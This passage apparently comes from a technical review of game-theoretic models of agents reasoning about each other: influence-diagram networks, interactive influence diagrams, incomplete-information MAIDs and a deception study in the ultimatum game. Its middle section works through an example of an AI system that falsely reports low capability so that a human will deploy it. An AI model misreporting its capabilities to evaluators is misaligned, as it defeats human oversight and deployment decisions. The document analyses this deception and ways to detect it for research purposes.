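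Gal and Pfeffer also used a network to play rock, paper, scissors. Their program looks for patterns in recent rounds that suggest the opponent's next move. Suppose the pattern suggests rock. An opponent who follows the pattern will play rock. One who expects the program to answer with paper will play scissors, and one who expects the program to counter scissors with rock will play paper. Another step of reasoning leads back to rock, so three blocks are enough. The program learns during play how likely its opponent is to be using each block, and chooses the best response.

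It played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten top programs from an earlier competition, and won them all. But Gal and Pfeffer had limited the rivals to the last 100 rounds of history (their own program used only four). They had also stopped Iocaine Powder, the winner of that competition, from switching to random equilibrium play when it was losing, as it normally did. No one can gain on average against such play, so the original Iocaine Powder would probably have lost by less. The experiment is better evidence that Gal and Pfeffer's program could work out how its opponents were reasoning than that it was the stronger player.

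### Interactive influence diagrams

A network of influence diagrams describes a game from the outside, and its solution is an equilibrium. In *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi, Zeng and Chen want a diagram that a single agent can use to decide what to do. They object that a game may have several equilibria, with no clear way for the agent to choose one, and that an equilibrium rule can be a poor response to another agent who isn't playing the equilibrium. For example, if a chooser always picks heads, a guesser who tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, but could win them all by always guessing heads.

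An interactive influence diagram has the usual chance, decision and utility nodes, plus a model node for each other agent. The values of a model node are candidate models of that agent, and the deciding agent assigns a probability to each. A candidate can be an ordinary influence diagram, another interactive one or a fixed distribution over actions.

The nesting always ends at level 0. A level-2 diagram contains level-1 models, which contain level-0 models, in which all other agents are part of the environment. The agent solves the lowest models first and works upwards. At each step, it replaces a candidate model with a chance node that gives equal probability to all the actions that are optimal in that model. The result is an ordinary single-agent influence diagram. The agent does not need to find an equilibrium, because no model refers back to the level above it.

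A good model of another agent can be valuable when that agent knows more. In one of Doshi and colleagues' examples, two agents each face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one. The first agent correctly hears which side the growling comes from only 65% of the time, and the second 95% of the time. But the first agent is 95% reliable at hearing the second open a door. If the second agent opens the right-hand door, the tiger is probably on the left. The reliability of this inference depends on how accurately the first agent models what the second wants and how well it hears.

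Doshi and colleagues note that their diagram is a special case of Gal and Pfeffer's network, with one decision per block. The diagram contains only the deciding agent's view. To find out whether that view is mistaken, the analyst has to compare it with a separate description of how the other agent actually decides.

The method needs more computation over time because the other agent's beliefs change with everything it does and sees, and each possible history produces a new candidate model. M initial models can become as many as M × (number of actions × number of observations)^(T − 1) after T steps. With two actions and two observations, two initial models can become 524,288 after ten steps. Doshi and colleagues limit the number by grouping models that are likely to produce the same behaviour and keeping a few from each group.

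### Incomplete-information MAIDs

Foxabbott and colleagues' incomplete-information MAID represents both the real game and the agents' views of it. It is built from "subjective MAIDs", each of which consists of a MAID and, for each agent, a probability distribution over subjective MAIDs. The analyst marks one subjective MAID as the true one. Subjective MAIDs can refer to themselves and to each other, so two are enough to represent an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. The main restriction is that all agents know their own beliefs. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the true model.

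Their main example is about an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system knows its capability and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. A human then decides whether to deploy the system. The human is testing for honesty, but the system thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities:

| | True game | Game the system believes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
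| What the human sees | Capability and report | Report only |
| Human's payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| Human's payoff from not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| System's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

The system also believes that its version is common knowledge. The human knows the true game and knows what the system believes.

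Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such a model has a Nash equilibrium if it is finite and no agent forgets anything, but they argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong solution. The human's policy has to cover both the true game and the game that exists only in the system's beliefs. The human is certain that the second game is not real, so anything the human does there counts as a best response, including deploying at random. But the system thinks the human believes that game is real, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour there.

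The problem is worse than their example suggests, because an equilibrium can give the imagined human any rule. If the imagined human deploys only systems that report high capability, the system's best response is always to report high capability. This is also an equilibrium, even though the imagined human is deploying the systems they should fear.

The alternative is to cut the hierarchy off at a finite depth and solve it from the bottom, much as Doshi and colleagues do. The deepest models fix the policies of everyone except one agent, which leaves that agent with a single-agent problem. The analyst solves it, puts the resulting policy into the model one level up and repeats. For the deployment example, Foxabbott and colleagues start from the assumption that the imagined human expects honest reports:

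| Step | Who decides | Expectation about the other | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The human, as the system imagines them | The system reports honestly | Deploy if the report is "low" |
| 2 | The system | The human follows step 1 | Always report "low" |
| 3 | The real human | The system follows step 2 | Deploy if the report is honest |

The system expects the human to deploy it every time, for a payoff of 1. But when its capability is high, the human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy it. The system's average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and it would have got 1 by being honest. The human's average payoff is 0.9.

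The system has a detailed model of a human decision-maker, but its report fails the path test as a model of the actual human. If that human adopted a different decision rule while the system's beliefs stayed the same, the system would still report low capability.

The second level of belief, the human's view of what the system believes, has no effect on the outcome here because the human sees both the capability and the report, so the best decision is the same whatever rule the system follows. The second level does matter if the capability is hidden from the human but the human still wants honesty. Suppose also that 30% of systems have high capability. A human who takes reports at face value expects a payoff of 1 from deploying a system that reports low capability. But the system always reports low capability, so the true average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. A human who understands what the system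 is trying to do would refuse to deploy it.

Foxabbott and colleagues say their solution guarantees common knowledge of rationality, but this is true only down to the lowest level, where the analyst has to assume a policy. In their example, the assumed policy is honesty, which a system that wants to be deployed would not choose in the game it believes in. The choice of assumed policy can change the result. Suppose the imagined human instead expects the system always to report low capability. If 10% of systems are highly capable, the human should still deploy it, since this is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If 30% are, the human should refuse, and the system no longer has a reason to report low capability.

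### When deeper reasoning wins and when it loses

Solving from the bottom gives each agent a definite level of reasoning, and an agent can be wrong about the other's level. In the hidden-guess game, let a level-0 chooser always pick heads. A level-1 guesser responds by naming heads, a level-2 chooser responds to that guesser by picking tails, and a level-3 guesser responds by naming tails. The winners are:

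| | Level-0 chooser (heads) | Level-2 chooser (tails) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level-1 guesser (heads) | Guesser | Chooser |
| Level-3 guesser (tails) | Chooser | Guesser |

Each player beats an opponent one level below. But the level-3 guesser loses to the level-0 chooser, who does not model the guesser. A level-4 chooser would pick heads again, so the pattern repeats every four levels. Reasoning further ahead helps only if the opponent does what the reasoner expects. A guesser who cannot tell which chooser they face can toss a fair coin, as in the equilibrium with correct beliefs, and win half the time against any of them.

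If the guesser infers the chooser's rule from earlier rounds, the guess passes the path test, but the chooser can still outwit the guesser. A chooser who knows that the guesser does this can pick heads for 20 rounds worth 1 each, losing most of them, and then pick tails to win a round worth 100. The chooser followed the rule "heads until the stakes are high" throughout, but the guesser considered only rules with a fixed probability of heads.

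### Deception in the ultimatum game

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar trick in the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts, and otherwise both get nothing.

The simplest senders, at level −1, have no model of the receiver. Some make random offers. The others want to keep as much as possible, and value only the amount they keep above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. The receiver, at level 0, uses the offers to infer which type of sender it faces. Refusing low offers pushes a threshold sender to offer more but doesn't affect a random sender, so the receiver should accept whatever a random sender offers.

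A level-1 sender can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. On average, the level-1 sender keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if the sender's threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if it is 0.5.

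The receiver's calculations are correct for the senders it considers, but the real sender is not among them. Alon and colleagues argue that better inference can't fix this, because an agent at one level cannot fully model an agent at a higher level. That is true within their hierarchy, although this particular trick would be easier to spot if the receiver also considered a sender that starts high and then drops. The sender could then look for something else to imitate. Alon and colleagues expect deception whenever the receiver would treat another type of sender more favourably.

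Their remedy is for the receiver to check whether any sender on its list could plausibly have produced what it has seen. A random sender would make 11 offers of 0.1 or less in a row only about seven times in a billion, so a long run of low offers is suspicious even if the receiver has no idea who would make them. The check has two parts:

- *Pattern:* the receiver compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and compares the result with 200 simulated sequences for each type of sender. A sequence with too much repetition compresses unusually well.
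- *Reward:* the receiver compares its total winnings with the totals it would expect from each type.

A type that fails either part is ruled out for the rest of the game. Once every type has failed, the receiver refuses all further offers, which leaves both players with nothing. The level-1 sender can predict when the check will be triggered, so the threat influences its offers from the start. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and give away enough to keep the receiver's total plausible. The gap between the two players' incomes narrows.

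The cost depends on how strict the check is. Alon and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each of 25 combinations of settings. Under strict settings, the receiver often mistook random senders for deceivers and lost money by refusing offers it should have accepted. Their definitions make such errors likely. In one setting they illustrate, the receiver's total must fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A random sender would fail that test about 60% of the time in any one round, and a single failure is permanent.

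Even against the deceptive sender, the receiver does not always benefit from the check. With a threshold of 0.5, the sender makes acceptable offers only under lenient settings, because stricter ones would make it give away more than the deal is worth to it. With a threshold of 0.1, it stays within the limits for as long as it benefits from doing so, then triggers the check and ends the cooperation. Under some settings the receiver earns about as much as without the check, but under others it earns less than half as much. The gap between the players can therefore shrink while both end up worse off.
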